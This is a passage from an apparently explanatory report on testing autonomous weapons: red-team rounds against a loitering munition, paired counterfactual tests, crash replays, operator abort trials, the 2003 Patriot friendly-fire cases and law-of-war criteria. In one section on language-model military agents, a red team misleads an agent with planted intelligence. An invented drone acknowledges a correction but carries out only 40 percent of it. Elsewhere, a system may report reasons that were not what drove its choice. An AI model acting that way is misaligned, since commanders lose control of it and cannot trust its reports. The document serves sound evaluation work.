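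Even a very good red team may think only of tactics it already knows. One limitation of adversarial testing, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, is that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat. The guidebook recommends repeating the tests with varied attacks as testers learn more about the system.

Automated attackers can help find weaknesses that people have missed. People had played and studied KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used its weaknesses before their program found them. Tseng and colleagues found the trick that does not use a ring by starting from an early version of the attacker, from before it began using rings. A red team can similarly start some of its searches from scratch.

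However, a Go attacker can choose only among legal moves, and researchers can list them all. A search program for testing a weapon can try moving decoys or hiding soldiers under boxes only if someone has included those actions. Marines who have spent the week with a robot may be better at thinking of such actions than its engineers. The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. A red-team report should list the actions available to the team and its programs, so that readers can see what is missing.

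### A red-team result for the munition

The numbers in this example are invented. The threat model describes an enemy who wants the munition to dive on something other than a listed vehicle. He has two recovered munitions, can run their program freely and can work for up to 90 person-days on each round. The test has at most four rounds, and a new team plays the enemy in the last one. The munition passes if the best attack in the last round causes wrong dives in fewer than 15 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence.

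| Round | Best attack | Person-days to find it | Hours to set it up once | Wrong dives in 40 fresh flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plywood tank with a stove | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| 2 | Decoy with more realistic heat | 35 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | Towed decoy | 70 | 30 | 9 |
| 4, new team | Lorry disguised as a tank | 88 | 60 | 2 |

In ordinary trials, all four versions attacked the wrong target in fewer than 1 percent of flights, so those trials did not reveal the difference between the first version and the last. The repairs also reduced recognition of real tanks from 96 to 95 percent, the minimum the specification allows.

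Two wrong dives in 40 flights give an upper bound of 14.9 percent, so the munition narrowly passes. The bound applies to the disguised lorry, not to attacks that the new team failed to find. A low rate is also not always reassuring. If the enemy puts out 20 disguised lorries and each draws one munition, the chance of at least one wrong dive is 64 percent, assuming independent outcomes and the observed rate of 5 percent. A dive on an empty lorry wastes a munition, but if the enemy has filled the lorry with prisoners, one dive may be all he wants. The report should list the attacks that could be used in that way.

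The other routes need separate results, because a decoy's success rate and the time needed to break into a computer can't be meaningfully combined. In 30 flights with false position signals, the munition left its permitted area three times. The maker's checks caught four of the six changes the red team planted in the training data. The team took 11 person-days to get into the ground station and change the list of vehicle types.

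The munition fails the buyer's separate limit for intrusion, which was that nobody should be able to change the list within 90 person-days. An enemy who can change the list does not need to disguise a lorry. The next repair should be to the ground station, and the red team should then attack it again.

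## Counterfactual tests that change one fact at a time

The weapon wrongly dived at the red team's disguised lorry twice in 40 flights, but that result is not enough to tell which part of the disguise caused the errors. Testers can find out with a counterfactual test, which repeats the situation with one fact changed. The term "counterfactual test" has no settled meaning in defence documents, and people use it for three different methods.

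In a paired test, testers run a scene twice, changing one fact, and compare the weapon's decisions. In a replay, they take a recorded event, such as an earlier flight, and work out what the weapon would have done under other conditions. In a baseline comparison, they ask what a human crew or a simpler weapon would have done in the same case. A maker that claims to have done "counterfactual testing" should specify which of these it did.

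### Two ways to fail a paired test

Some facts should change the decision to attack and others should not. Replacing a tank with an ambulance is a decisive change, while moving a cloud is irrelevant. Testers therefore calculate two error rates:

false-change rate = pairs in which an irrelevant change altered the decision / all pairs with an irrelevant change

missed-change rate = pairs in which a decisive change left the decision the same / all pairs with a decisive change

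Either rate alone is misleading. A munition that attacks everything has a false-change rate of zero, because its decision never changes, but its missed-change rate is 100 percent. A munition that decided by tossing a coin would score 50 percent on both.

Testers should count only pairs in which the first decision was correct. If the munition ignores a tank and then ignores the ambulance that replaces it, its decision has not changed, but its error was missing the tank, not attacking the ambulance.

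Testers also need to know how often the decision changes when the facts stay the same. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for a program that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. Reordering the list changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second in about 1% of cases. When they later removed objects to see which ones mattered, they ignored speed changes smaller than 2 metres per second.

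### A munition that relies on the ground

The numbers in this example are invented. The acceptance set has 1,000 scenes, half of them with tanks, and the munition makes the right decision in 95 percent of all the scenes. The testers pick 200 scenes in which it attacked a tank on churned ground, replace the tank with a civilian lorry, and leave the background unchanged. The munition still attacks in 60 of them, so its missed-change rate is 30 percent. If the scenes are independent, the true rate is probably between 24 and 37 percent.

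The testers then vary the ground as well.

| Version of the 200 scenes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tank on churned ground, repeated unchanged | 196 |
| Civilian lorry on churned ground | 60 |
| Tank on undisturbed ground | 156 |
| Civilian lorry on undisturbed ground | 4 |

Smoothing the ground under the tank stops the attack in 44 scenes, a false-change rate of 22 percent. Camera noise alone stops it in four. Smoothing the ground under the lorry stops nearly all the wrong attacks. The munition evidently responds to both the vehicle and the ground.

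The munition's accuracy did not reveal this because tanks and churned ground usually appeared together in the acceptance set. Of the 500 scenes with tanks, 475 had churned ground, and of the 500 without tanks, only 25 did. If the munition attacked 30 percent of the vehicles in those 25 scenes, the seven or eight mistakes would lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A program that ignored vehicles and attacked whenever the ground was churned would also score 95 percent.

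Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a program learns a rule that works on its training and test pictures but fails when conditions change. Training rewards the correct label however the program reaches it, and the ground may be an easier cue than the vehicle because it fills more of the picture.

A classifier can seem to recognise an object while relying on something else in the pictures, and paired tests are a direct way to look for this fault. An old story describes an army classifier that seemed to recognise tanks until someone noticed that the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The story is probably a legend, since versions disagree about the weather and who built the classifier, and nobody seems to have found the original study.

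The maker can retrain the program with added pictures of tanks on undisturbed ground and lorries on churned ground. The testers then need new pairs with new backgrounds, since the retrained program may rely on another coincidence, such as the fence posts round the range.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Paired tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed in the 1990s for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. For example, the sine of *x* must equal the sine of π − *x*, so if a calculator gives clearly different values for the two, a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct value.

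The method eases the oracle problem because testers need to know only how two outputs should relate. Two officers may disagree about whether the munition should attack a tank parked beside a house, but they can agree that the colour of the front door should make no difference. If repainting the door changes the decision, the testers have found a fault without having to decide which officer is right.

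But a munition that attacks an ambulance whatever the colour of its door passes the test, even though it is wrong every time. Testers can also be wrong about whether the munition's response should change, because an edit may change what the object is. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), which tests programs that outline objects in pictures, edits surface patterns, surroundings and materials, and allows for the correct label to change with some of these edits. Similarly, a tank is still a tank when painted like a bus, but replacing it with a plywood copy changes the correct label.

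In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 3,181 pairs of real driving scenes, with and without one added hazard, such as an object blocking the lane. The human driver's original path may run through the new hazard, so it can no longer be used as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead marked an area around each hazard and checked whether the planned path entered it.

The seven planning programs in the test entered the marked area in 78 to 92 percent of scenes. The program that changed its path most after the hazard appeared still entered the area in 79 percent. A system can therefore change its decision without making a better one. A munition might spare a lorry but attack the car beside it, so testers should record what it attacks as well as whether it attacks.

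The programs planned from fixed pictures and could not correct the path as the car got closer, so these percentages are not crash rates. The benchmark also contains only added hazards, so a program that braked hard in every scene would do well on the benchmark's two main safety measures. Detecting such a program would require pairs of scenes with irrelevant changes.

In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 400 pairs for each of four edits, two decisive (removing the vehicle ahead and adding a pedestrian) and two irrelevant (turning day into night and adding rain). They measured how far each edit shifted an image encoder's numerical representation of the scene, then divided the average shift for the decisive edits by the average for the irrelevant ones. Three general-purpose encoders scored between 0.19 and 0.43, so night and rain shifted their representations more than the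 vehicle or the pedestrian did. The encoder that the team had trained for driving scored 1.41.

That is a good sign for the new encoder, but the team measured the encoder's internal numbers rather than the car's decisions. A pedestrian can shift those numbers a lot without making the car brake. A ratio below 1 is not necessarily a fault, since nightfall changes the whole image and a pedestrian changes only a small part of it.

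### Keeping the change to one fact

Replacing a tank with a lorry also changes the shadow, the height and the heat of the engine. On a test range, the sun moves while the testers tow the tank away. If the munition attacks the tank but not the lorry, it may have responded to the vehicle's shape or only to its hot engine. The testers can warm the lorry's engine and repeat the flight, but they can't match every other condition.

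Editing pictures is faster and changes less of the scene, but the editing can affect the result. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a set of driving pictures made by removing one object at a time and filling each gap with realistic background. Earlier researchers had blacked the objects out, but a black patch on a road is itself unusual, so a program's reaction to it is poor evidence of how the program would behave without the object.

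Mistakes in realistic edits can be harder to see. Yang and colleagues warn that editing can "fail silently", for example by leaving part of a vehicle in view or altering other traffic. Two people checked every edited picture, and the team rejected 1.82 percent of the first attempts. Luo and colleagues had an AI model review all their edits, then inspected 168 of the approved pairs by hand and found that five, or about 3 percent, failed. If 3 percent of a weapon's test pairs were faulty, testers could hardly use them to show an error rate below 1 percent.

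People may also miss traces of editing that a classifier picks up. To check for these, the testers can make a sham edit, using the same tool to replace the tank with another of the same type. If the munition then stops attacking, the edit itself is probably the cause. The testers should repeat some pairs with real vehicles, because an edited picture needs the same kind of validation as a simulator.

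Even with perfect edits, testers can miss a cue's effect when another cue is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the munition attacks whenever it detects either a gun barrel or churned earth. In a scene with both, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The testers find the dependence only if they remove both, so it helps to test all four combinations of the two cues.

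### Replaying recorded events

If a munition attacked a tractor, testers can feed the recorded camera images to a new version of its program and check whether it would attack again. Once the new version steers differently, the recorded images no longer match what the camera would see, so the testers need a simulator to generate the rest.

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published a detailed civilian example, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It starts from the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The Waymo team then replaced the human drivers one at a time with the company's software. The team let the software approach at its normal speed, but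 adjusted the timing so that the vehicles would still collide if neither took evasive action.

After exclusions, the team had 72 crashes with 91 drivers for the software to replace. In 52 cases, the original driver had made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and the software avoided every collision. In the other 39 cases, the driver had to respond to someone else's move. The software prevented 82 percent of these collisions and made another 10 percent less severe. It made no difference in the remaining 8 percent, where another vehicle struck the car from behind.

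The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the unexpected moves included running red lights, which the software is programmed not to do. More importantly, the records contain only crashes that human drivers had. If the software sometimes brakes sharply for a harmless shadow and causes a collision that a person would not, no replay of human crashes would start from that situation. For the same reason, replaying incidents in which crews hit the wrong vehicle would be a poor way to discover that the munition attacks tractors on ploughed fields.

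Scanlon and colleagues also caution that they reconstructed only one version of each crash, from limited evidence. A slightly different speed or starting position might have changed the outcome. Testers could replay each incident hundreds of times, varying the details within the uncertainty of the records, and report how often the munition attacks.

Testers can also change how someone else in the recording behaves. In one scene in *CounterScene* (2026), a car joining from a side road originally gave way. In the altered version, it pulls out and causes a crash while the rest of the traffic keeps moving. Replays like this cover dangers that nearly happened, but the results depend on how well the simulator predicts everyone's reactions.

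The Waymo simulations assumed that the other driver would not react, which is cautious on a road because a real driver would often brake. In a war, the same assumption may make the weapon look better than it is, because an enemy who sees a munition ignore his first decoy can change the second. The enemy in the recording was responding to the old munition, so a replay becomes less reliable as soon as the new munition acts differently.

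### Comparison with a human crew

A buyer may accept a munition that makes mistakes if the alternatives make more. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tried to make such a comparison for driving software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022). In 16 simulated conflicts where the car had to brake or swerve urgently, they compared the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always looking at the danger. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model.

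No real driver is always attentive, so the model is a more demanding baseline than an average driver. But two collisions out of 16 is a small difference, and Waymo built the software, the simulator and the driver model. The model also starts from the speed and position set by the software. This was a deliberate choice to isolate the last-moment response, but it means the comparison doesn't account for a driver who would have slowed down earlier.

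The same issue may apply to a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), the company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, noted that the crash happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough. If the model again started from the car's own speed, its result does not help answer that question, because a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 miles per hour.

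Testers of the munition could easily repeat this mistake by showing an experienced crew the last ten seconds of video before each attack and asking whether to fire. The crew then has to judge from the munition's angle and distance. If the crew had been in control from the start, it might have circled again, called another unit or never launched there. A fairer comparison begins at the decision to launch and gives the crew the equipment and time it would have in practice.

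The choice of baseline can also decide the result. A munition that wrongly attacks one lorry in 20 may compare well with artillery that shells the whole area but badly with a crew using a guided missile. The buyer should compare it with whatever the commander would otherwise use in that situation.

### Recording what the weapon perceived and why it chose

Paired tests can show that the munition's decision depends on the ground, but they don't always show where in the program the fault lies. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection, and argue that testers need to see inside each stage as well as measure outward performance.

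Suppose the munition dives on a lorry parked near a tank. The fault may be in perception, if it labelled the lorry a tank. It may be in reasoning, if it labelled both vehicles correctly but predicted that the tank would drive to where the lorry stood. Or it may be in selection, if the labels and prediction were correct but it attacked the lorry anyway because its battery was nearly empty and the program ranked a poor target above none. Each fault needs a different repair, but the wreckage would look the same in all three cases.

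Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect internal picture of the world from an incomplete one. If the munition stores the type and position of every vehicle but cannot store the presence of people, its picture can be accurate but inadequate. Better recognition of vehicles would not stop it from diving on a tank surrounded by a crowd.

The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night illustrates the need for records. Before investigators had finished, there were several possible explanations. The car might have misclassified her as a harmless object, misjudged her position or wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have identified the danger but left the braking to the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board later established that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her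 as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

A diagnosis also helps the buyer decide what to do about a fault. Sparrow and colleagues separate problems that users must live with, those that engineers can reduce only by making something else worse, and those that engineers can fix. The munition's reliance on churned earth is probably fixable with better training pictures. If engineers raised the score at which it dives, it would spare more lorries but miss more tanks. If a lorry under a camouflage net looks identical to a tank through the munition's camera, neither change will help, and the commander needs to know that before launching.

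Haugh and colleagues call the measurement of a system's internal states "cognitive instrumentation" and compare it with measuring temperature and pressure in a machine. For the munition, a useful record would include the camera images, each object detected and its score, the predicted movements, the options the program compared and the action it chose, with times and the software version. A small munition has little memory or power for storing this record, and the warhead destroys any data not yet transmitted. Test flights without a warhead avoid that loss.

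A complete record of a system's internal states is too complicated for anyone to understand, and a short extract may leave out what mattered. Haugh and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest set of measurements that supports a sound explanation.

Some designers would rather have the system report its reasons. Haugh and colleagues consider this promising, but point out that testers would still have to measure the system's internal states to verify the reports. The munition might report that it detected a gun barrel even though it dived because churned earth had raised the score just enough.

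Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show that attention scores can be a very poor guide to what influenced a program's decision. These scores govern how much information the program takes from each part of its input, and many engineers use them to explain its decisions. The researchers checked the scores in more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes by removing each object in turn and measuring how much the planned speed or path changed.

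The best-performing method of reading the scores found the object that mattered 98 percent of the time on straight roads with one lane in each direction, where at most one object mattered. It found only 49 percent of the objects that mattered on straight roads with several lanes and two such objects. The scores also produced many false alarms. Even at the method's most selective setting, when it picked out a single object on a single-lane straight road, that object influenced the car only 28 percent of the time. At one junction, the scores pointed to a vehicle driving away and missed the one crossing the car's path.

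Single edits can also check more detailed explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses them to identify what particular features inside a driving program respond to. For each picture, an AI model proposes one edit from a list of ten, such as turning a traffic light from green to red or removing a pedestrian. If none of the ten fits, the researchers skip the picture. The short list makes the edits easier to control, but a feature that responds to something not on the list could go unexplained.

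Testers can check the munition's stated reasons in the same way. If it reports a gun barrel, they can remove the barrel from the picture and run the program again. If it still attacks, they can remove the churned earth as well.

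## Testing human control and compliance with the law of war

In service, a commander decides where and when to release the munition and under what rules, and an operator watches its video and can order it to break off a dive. The operator may stop a mistake by the classifier before it does harm, but a munition with a good classifier can still kill bystanders if the commander releases it over a market. The unit under test is therefore the weapon together with its operator, commander and rules of use. Testers who examine only the munition are assuming that the operator and commander will perform their roles correctly.

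Test crews should resemble the crews who will use the munition in the field. The maker's engineers would do too well because they know its weaknesses. If soldiers supervise it after two days of hurried instruction, testers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the munition or the instruction.

### What testers can measure

The numbers in this example are invented. A dive lasts 15 seconds. An abort order takes 2 seconds to reach the munition, and the munition is too low to pull up in the last 3 seconds. That leaves the operator 10 seconds to notice a mistake, decide and press the button. Twelve crews each supervise 200 dives in a simulator connected to the real control station. Testers plant ten wrong dives in each crew's 200, or 120 in all.

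| Outcome | Wrong dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crew noticed the mistake at some point | 96 | 80% |
| Crew ordered an abort within 10 seconds | 66 | 55% |
| Munition received the order and broke off | 60 | 50% |

The maker could truthfully report that crews noticed 80 percent of the munition's mistakes, but the crews stopped only half of them. If the munition dives at the wrong thing in 1 percent of flights, stopping half of those dives would lower the rate to 0.5 percent. The best crew stopped nine of its ten wrong dives and the worst stopped one, so a commander can't count on any one crew to match the average. The buyer would learn more from testing more crews than from giving the same crews more dives.

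The crews also aborted 114 of the 2,280 correct dives, or 5 percent. Testers need this figure too, because an operator could stop every mistaken dive by aborting all dives. They should also repeat the test with as many munitions per operator as the rules allow, and have several dive at once.

The abort function needs separate trials with real munitions and degraded communications. A complete loss of the link is the easy case, because the munition and the control station can both detect it. An enemy might instead jam only the signal to the munition, so that the operator can see a mistake but can't stop it. Or the video might arrive five seconds late, so that the operator approves an attack on a scene that has already changed.

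The rules have to state in advance what the munition should do in each case. An enemy can use jamming to defeat a munition that breaks off its attack when it loses the link, or to end the operator's control over one that carries on. Suppose the rule is to break off, and the munition does so in 37 of 40 flights with jamming. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of failure to break off could be as high as 18 percent.

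Testers can also test whether operators can predict what the munition will do. They pause a recorded flight, ask the operator whether the munition will dive, circle again or ignore an object, and then resume the recording. If the munition ignores nine objects in ten, an operator who always says "ignore" will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding how the munition behaves. Many of the scenes should therefore come from near the boundaries where the munition's behaviour changes. An operator who is right in 95 percent of ordinary scenes but only 55 percent of boundary scenes doesn't know when to be careful.

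Commanders need a different test, because they choose an area and a time rather than a target. They can estimate how many wrong attacks a weapon would make if released over a given area, and testers can compare those estimates with trial results.

### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is over-reliance on automation. It leads operators to monitor the machine less closely and accept its recommendations without thinking, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Patriot air-defence system and the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers.

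To measure the bias, testers need to know what crews would have decided without the machine. They can run a paired test of the crews by showing them the same difficult scenes of a recovery truck and changing only the recommendation on the screen, with different crews seeing different versions. The results here are invented.

| Recommendation on the screen | Scenes in which crews attack the truck |
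|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Not a target" | 4% |
| "Tank" | 46% |

A wrong recommendation nearly quadruples the crews' errors, but a right one cuts them by two thirds. The bias is therefore not in itself a reason to remove the recommendations. If the munition is right in a share *a* of such scenes, crews that see its recommendations attack the truck at a rate of

0.04*a* + 0.46(1 − *a*)

This is below the unaided 12 percent only if *a* is above about 0.81. In scenes where the munition is right less often than that, the crew does better without its advice.

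Planted errors should be rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. One dive in 20 was wrong in the simulator, but in service one in 100 may be wrong, and crews may go weeks without seeing one. Testers can give some crews several long, uneventful shifts before the first error. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An army could similarly plant errors during training flights without warheads.

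The errors that testers plant should also be ones the munition really makes, such as the attacks on recovery trucks and disguised lorries that the search and the red team found. If testers plant an obvious error, such as a dive at a cow, they will learn little about whether crews can catch the munition's real errors. A crew, like a second program that can veto the classifier, needs testing on the cases the classifier gets wrong, because a hazy picture that misleads the classifier may also mislead the crew.

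Operators can also trust a machine too little. If its recommendations are often incomprehensible, operators may stop reading them and miss the useful ones. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. Such monitoring would reveal an operator who accepts every recommendation or none.

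### The Patriot friendly-fire cases of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's task was to destroy ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Patriot system's computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, challenged it, got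 no reply and fired.

The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked a wider picture of air traffic.

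These were among eight contributory factors that the board named. Another was the computer's very broad criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to match the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a different moment.

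US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It also found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew would therefore have passed a test of whether they followed the rules.

On 2 April, a Navy F/A-18 was returning to its carrier from central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a report on Central Command's findings, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Whatever made the jet look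 like a missile may have misled all three, in which case their agreement was weaker evidence than if their errors had been independent. The published summary did not explain the mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition flights. US batteries also engaged two friendly aircraft. That is only one wrong engagement per 20,500 flights, but 18 percent of the batteries' 11 engagements. When real targets are this rare, even a very low error rate per aircraft can make a large share of attacks wrong.

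Earlier tests had found part of the problem. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and crews' training did not include the warnings. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked whether operators could. The Defense Science Board points out that exercises had also repeatedly shown that IFF performed poorly. Assessments of how soldiers used Patriot concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. When tests did expose human errors, officials usually called them training problems to fix later, and most went unfixed.

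Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists changes including satellite radio links with higher headquarters and software that better identifies and classifies aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an identification friend or foe (IFF) check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army also tried out a larger coordination centre, which might make the decision to fire instead of two people in a van.

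When the Army tested the centre and new software, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, according to Hawley. The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the results did not show which errors came from the equipment and which from the training. Test planners also rewrote events to suit what the crews could do, which made the test easier to complete but less informative. The Army's independent evaluator could expect the managers responsible for equipment to provide a plan to fix problems, but had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible for training.

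Patriot's criteria were programmed rules, which are easier to examine than a learned classifier, but this did not help because the people who could have corrected the faults did not act on the test results.

### Testing how an AI agent interprets orders

Patriot crews worked with fixed controls. A military agent built on a language model takes orders in ordinary sentences and makes its own plan, so it may misread what the operator wants. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test for this. Operators write representative orders and record what they mean by each. A red team creates misleading settings, for example with planted intelligence or false sensor data, and testers compare the agent's interpretations with the recorded meanings. If *d*ᵢ is the distance between the two for order *i*, from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for a completely different one, the score for *N* orders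 is

1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *d*ᵢ

Under the proposal, testers also measure how fully an agent follows a correction by dividing the actual change in its behaviour by the change the operator intended. In an invented scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. Its ratio is 0.4, below the proposed minimum of 0.6 for moderate corrections.

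The proposed score can hide serious misreadings. An agent that completely misreads 30 orders in 100 and understands the rest perfectly scores 0.7, which is just high enough to avoid the proposed alert. Testers should report results from clean and manipulated settings separately and list the worst misreadings. They also need people to judge how far apart two meanings are, and officers may disagree about what an ambiguous order means.

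### Turning the law of war into tests

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three of its main duties: to distinguish between civilians and combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. The law also protects people who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. None of these rules specifies an acceptable error rate, so testers have no legal pass mark. But they can measure many of the facts on which a legal judgement depends.

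| Rule | What testers can measure | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | How often the munition attacks ambulances, tractors and other civilian objects | Whether an object's use makes it a military target at that moment |
| Proportionality | How well the munition counts people near the target, and how far its fragments fly | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage |
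| Precautions | Whether the munition looks again, and whether an abort works when a bus drives up | Whether another weapon, time or place was feasible |
| Protection of the surrendering and wounded | How often the munition holds back from people with raised hands or lying injured in staged scenes | Whether an unclear act is a surrender, or whether an injured person is still fighting |

To test distinction, testers can score how the weapon classifies objects whose status is clear. But a civilian lorry can become a lawful target when it carries ammunition to the front, and it may look no different on camera. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Testers can check that the munition does not attack when its confidence score is low, but someone has to decide how much doubt should rule out an attack.

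To judge proportionality, an attacker compares the civilian harm he expects with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Suppose a family is sheltering in a house beside a tank. Destroying the tank brings a much greater advantage if it is firing on a hospital than if it has broken down, so whether the attack is proportionate depends on the wider battle, which the munition can't sense. A commander could set a simpler rule, such as no attack with anyone visible within 40 metres. Testers can measure how often the munition breaks this rule, but not whether 40 metres was right for that tank. The rule also doesn't protect the family, because they aren't visible inside the house.

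Precautions include cancelling an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Testers can drive a bus towards the target while the munition is diving and record whether the operator or the munition breaks off the attack in time. They can't score the commander's earlier choice of weapon in the same way, because the right choice depends on what else was available and how urgent the attack was.

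The munition targets vehicles, but soldiers sometimes climb out of them to surrender. Testers can stage such scenes with dummies and a munition without a warhead. If the program can't represent people, the commander would have to limit the munition to situations where surrender is very unlikely, or rely on an operator to notice a surrender. Even a program that recognises raised hands may be unable to tell whether a man with one arm up is surrendering, waving or holding a wound.

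Officers and military lawyers can independently assess recorded scenes for the judgements in the last column. Testers can score the scenes on which these assessors agree and report the others separately, with the reasons for disagreement. This produces evidence of what careful people would accept, but not a legal verdict. Under the law, commanders are judged on what they knew and could reasonably expect, so an unforeseen hit on an ambulance is not automatically a violation, and releasing the munition over a crowded town may be one even if it happens to hit only tanks.

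### What a weapons review needs

In a weapons review, a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with limits, such as using it only in daylight and away from towns. Those limits become part of the operating envelope, and testers should check that crews can keep to them.

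More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but outsiders know of only a small minority, probably around twenty, that review new weapons systematically. The true number may be higher, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), calls for new reviews after changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It also calls for testing so that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and effects in its expected use.

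For the munition, a reviewer would need error rates for each type of object and condition rather than a single accuracy figure, along with the number of independent trials behind each rate. The file should also include the red team's best attacks, the crews' results with planted errors, the area the warhead endangers, the software version and a list of untested conditions.

The maker's data alone are not enough, because the maker tests against its own specification, often on its own range and with its own staff. The munition's 97 percent recognition rate on a range is very weak evidence of how it will perform in a farming district full of tractors. In the Tornado case, the criteria were broad enough for any anti-radiation missile in the world. They may have suited a general-purpose product, but they were a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A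 state that buys the munition abroad therefore needs to test it with its own crews and rules, over terrain like that where it expects to fight.

### Can testing make an unpredictable weapon lawful?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that "unpredictable" covers weapons whose design or use prevents the operator from predicting the outcome of using force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty in November 2026, after a UN conference agreed to two more years of work without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

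*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) mainly argues that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander has to judge before release whether an attack will be proportionate, and can't do that without a good idea of its effects. Tests provide that knowledge only for situations similar to those tested, and when a weapon with a learned classifier is used in a town, nobody can say with much confidence which situations are similar enough. Even with a reliable error rate of 1 percent, the commander doesn't know whether a mistake will hit an empty lorry or a full bus. On this view, more trials can't make such a weapon lawful, because the missing knowledge concerns situations outside the trials.

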